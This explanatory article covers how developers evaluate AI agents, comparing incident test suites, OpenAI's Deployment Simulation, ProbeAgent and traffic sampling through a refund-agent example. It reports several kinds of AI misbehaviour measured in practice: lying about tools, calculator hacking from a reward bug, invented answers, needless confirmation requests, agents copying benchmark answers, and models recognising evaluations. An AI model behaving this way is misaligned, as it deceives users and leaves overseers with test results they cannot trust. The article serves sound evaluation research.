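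A test suite built from past incidents covers only the failures that somebody noticed and recorded. It can show whether those failures have returned, but not how often the agent fails overall. OpenAI built one set of tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. For a gender bias test, OpenAI chose prompts about ten times harder than normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten.

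A model that improves on old failures can also develop new ones. GPT-5.2 did better than its predecessor on prompts like those that had previously led ChatGPT to deceive users. But when a test removed the images a question referred to, GPT-5.2 was more likely than earlier models to invent an answer. OpenAI traced this partly to strict format requirements, such as answering with only an integer, which prevented the model from saying that the image was missing. A test suite built from the earlier deceptions would have shown the improvement but not the new problem.

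### How Deployment Simulation works

Deployment Simulation is the OpenAI forecasting method that used GPT-5.4 to imitate tools in its Codex test. For ordinary ChatGPT use, Williams and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Take a random sample of messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the user's message and remove everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
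3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the instructions for the grader, and measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

The messages are a random sample, so each kind of request appears about as often as it does in real use. The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They left out business customers, Codex and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

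They compared the method with two simpler forecasts. One used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, much like a suite of past incidents. The other used the previous model's rates unchanged.

### Predicting which problems will grow

The comparison with Challenging Prompts covered nine kinds of disallowed content across three model releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7.

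Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts involved extremist content. None of the models failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change, but the real rate rose, fell, then rose again. The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods disagreed, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. This is promising but not conclusive, particularly because the same categories appear in several releases.

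On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than guessing. Developers can't know in advance which changes will be large, so they can't use the method only where it works best. Most of the comparisons were also retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made a blind forecast, which they revised after the model's release but before they looked at the real results.

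### Predicting how often problems will occur

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also compared the forecast rates with the real ones. These are five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
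| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was excellent, even though the real rate more than tripled. Across all 20 categories, however, the simulation was no better than assuming that rates would stay the same. It did better in 11 categories and worse in 9, and its average error was slightly larger (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 steadier ones.

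The simulation also gave better rate estimates than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browsing tool to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for information. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* (2025) traces it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool, even when the model had nothing to look up.

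Nobody could have written an incident test for calculator hacking before it happened. When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release using earlier conversations, their automated search found the behaviour. This is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common problem, which the search found in hindsight.

The simulation predicted that the rate for GPT-5.4 would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A team that trusted the forecast would have thought the problem was almost gone.

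To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to messages from its own real conversations. The model and the mix of messages were the same, so any difference between the new responses and the original ones had to come from the test setup. The setup accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that their software for generating responses differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Before trusting a forecast for its next version, the shop could make a similar check by simulating the version it already runs.

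### Models can usually recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects a test than it does with real users. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether full trajectories came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of trajectories from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

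A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice it while working, or act on it. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned without prompting that it was probably in an alignment evaluation 26.8% of the time. It never did so in ordinary coding tests, although it could identify nearly all of them when asked. Developers can still remove the easy clues. The refund test should use a realistic customer name, an order history and the customer's own wording, with personal details replaced, instead of a customer called Test User with only one order.

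### Changing the details of an incident

Variants of the original incident can reveal a fix that is too narrow. The useful variants depend on what the developers suspect the fix has latched onto. For the shop, they might find this:

| Fix | Reworded message | Different items and prices | Two of three items returned | One of two items cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that refunds $25 for any scarf | Fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
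| Prompt rule for customers who return one item | Probably fixed | Probably fixed | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |
| Refund tool that calculates the amount from item numbers | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Not fixed |
| Refund and cancellation tools that both require item numbers | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

Here "fixed" means the agent no longer applies a request about some items to the whole order. It could still pick the wrong item.

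A language model can easily reword the message in bulk, but every fix in the table still passes when only the wording changes. Changing the prices, the number of items or the action takes more work, because the expected result changes too, but it separates a special case from a general repair. Variants can also all miss the same case. A hundred versions of the scarf order won't include a customer who paid with a gift card if nobody thought of gift cards, so developers should not count them as a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

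### Building new tasks from an explanation

ProbeAgent makes this search systematic by testing each explanation of a failure on new tasks. For example, an agent might analyse a spreadsheet but stop before saving its report. If it failed because it tends not to deliver files, it should also fail on a new task that asks it to query a database and save the results.

The full results for the 119 explanations that Huang and colleagues tested, out of 239 proposed, were:

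| Result in the new tasks | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error never recurred | 48 |
| It recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| It recurred in at least two thirds | 20 |
| The system tested fewer than three new tasks | 25 |

If developers had written a general fix for each of these explanations, many of those fixes would have addressed an error that doesn't occur elsewhere. However, an explanation isn't proven wrong just because the error doesn't recur in new tests. Suppose the agent makes the whole-order mistake in 15% of runs on any partial return, and the system tries three new tasks three times each. The mistake has a 23% chance of never appearing (0.85^9) and only a 33% chance of appearing in at least two of the three tasks. Developers need many more runs per task for intermittent failures like this one.

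ProbeAgent also groups failures by cause. It generated 347 test environments from 14 starting tasks, ran 22 combinations of models and scaffolds, and collected 1,244 failures. It turned these into 536 descriptions of specific mistakes. Two people checked 30 failures and accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions, while rejecting 83.3% of similar but wrong ones.

The groups are small, averaging about two failures each, and only 27 included failures from more than one combination of model and scaffold. When the researchers removed a rule that stopped loosely related failures from merging, the number of groups in a smaller set of 961 failures fell from 505 to 23, and one group contained 650 of the failures. A team can make its categories look broad or narrow by changing such a setting, so it should test whether one repair helps the whole group. Huang and colleagues tested whether errors recur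 but did not test whether fixing them improves agents.

### Hidden and rotating test sets

For each failure category, developers can use some incidents to guide repairs and hold back others for testing just before release. They should keep all variants of an incident in the same set, because otherwise a narrow fix could pass the held-back tests that closely resemble the incidents used to develop it.

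A release check should show developers as little as possible about its hidden cases, ideally only whether the version passed, because developers who see every failed trajectory can write a rule for each one. Ten releases can produce at most 1,024 different sequences of pass-or-fail results, which gives developers little information for tuning the agent to the hidden cases.

But if a hidden case reveals that the agent leaks customers' addresses, fixing the leak matters more than protecting the statistics, so developers have to look at the case. Once they have used a hidden case to make a fix, it belongs in the open set, and a new case should replace it. The shop could draw replacements from the latest month's incidents, which also keeps the hidden set closer to current use. To compare two versions of the agent, the shop has to run both on the new set.

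A lower pass rate on the hidden cases than on the open ones is a warning of possible overfitting. Suppose the agent passes 98% of 100 open cases and 90% of 100 hidden ones. The 8-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck alone. The developers may have overfitted to the open cases, or the hidden cases may be newer and harder. Running an older version of the agent on both sets would help to distinguish these explanations, because harder cases should lower that version's pass rate too.

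Hiding tests doesn't help if they all come from the same few incidents or if the answers are available elsewhere. Rogero cites a Cursor audit of 731 runs on a public coding benchmark, in which 63% of the agent's successful solutions were judged to have come from finding a known answer instead of working it out.

### Sampling current traffic

Random samples of recent requests are the best remedy for an unrepresentative suite. The shop could randomly sample 2,000 messages from last month, restore the data behind each one, have the new version respond in a sandbox, and grade the results. The sample would include requests that have never caused an incident, and its failure rate would estimate the rate for the shop's actual mix of customers.

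The sample has to be recent, especially for agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were informative for ordinary chat, and the old messages brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate. But for six categories closely connected with agents and tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. That multiple may be unstable, because a ratio can become huge when one of the rates is close to zero, but old chats clearly worked much worse for these behaviours.

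Even a recent sample can quickly become outdated. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. A new feature can also lead customers to make requests that no one has made before. The simulation generates only the next response, so it can miss failures that build up over a long conversation.

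OpenAI now reports results on both hard and representative prompts. The GPT-5.4 Thinking system card describes the representative prompts as mainly a check for worrying regressions, and OpenAI continued the practice with GPT-5.5.

### Why incident tests are still worth keeping

Random samples are inefficient for checking a known fault. Suppose 1% of the shop's conversations involve partial returns and the agent gets 15% of those wrong. The failure then affects 0.15% of all conversations, and the shop would need to sample about 2,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it once. The scarf test gives the same chance in 19 runs, about a hundredth as many, because every run recreates the situation where the failure occurs.

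Random sampling hardly works for very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and says such risks still need targeted tests. If the shop's agent once showed a customer somebody else's address, the shop needs a test that recreates that situation, even if it never appears in a month of sampled requests.

The shop should therefore run its incident tests on every version and report their results separately from the failure rate in current traffic. If the scarf test fails again, the developers have a fault to investigate, even if that rate is low. They also need the random sample, even when every incident test passes, to find out how the agent treats customers whose cases the tests don't cover.
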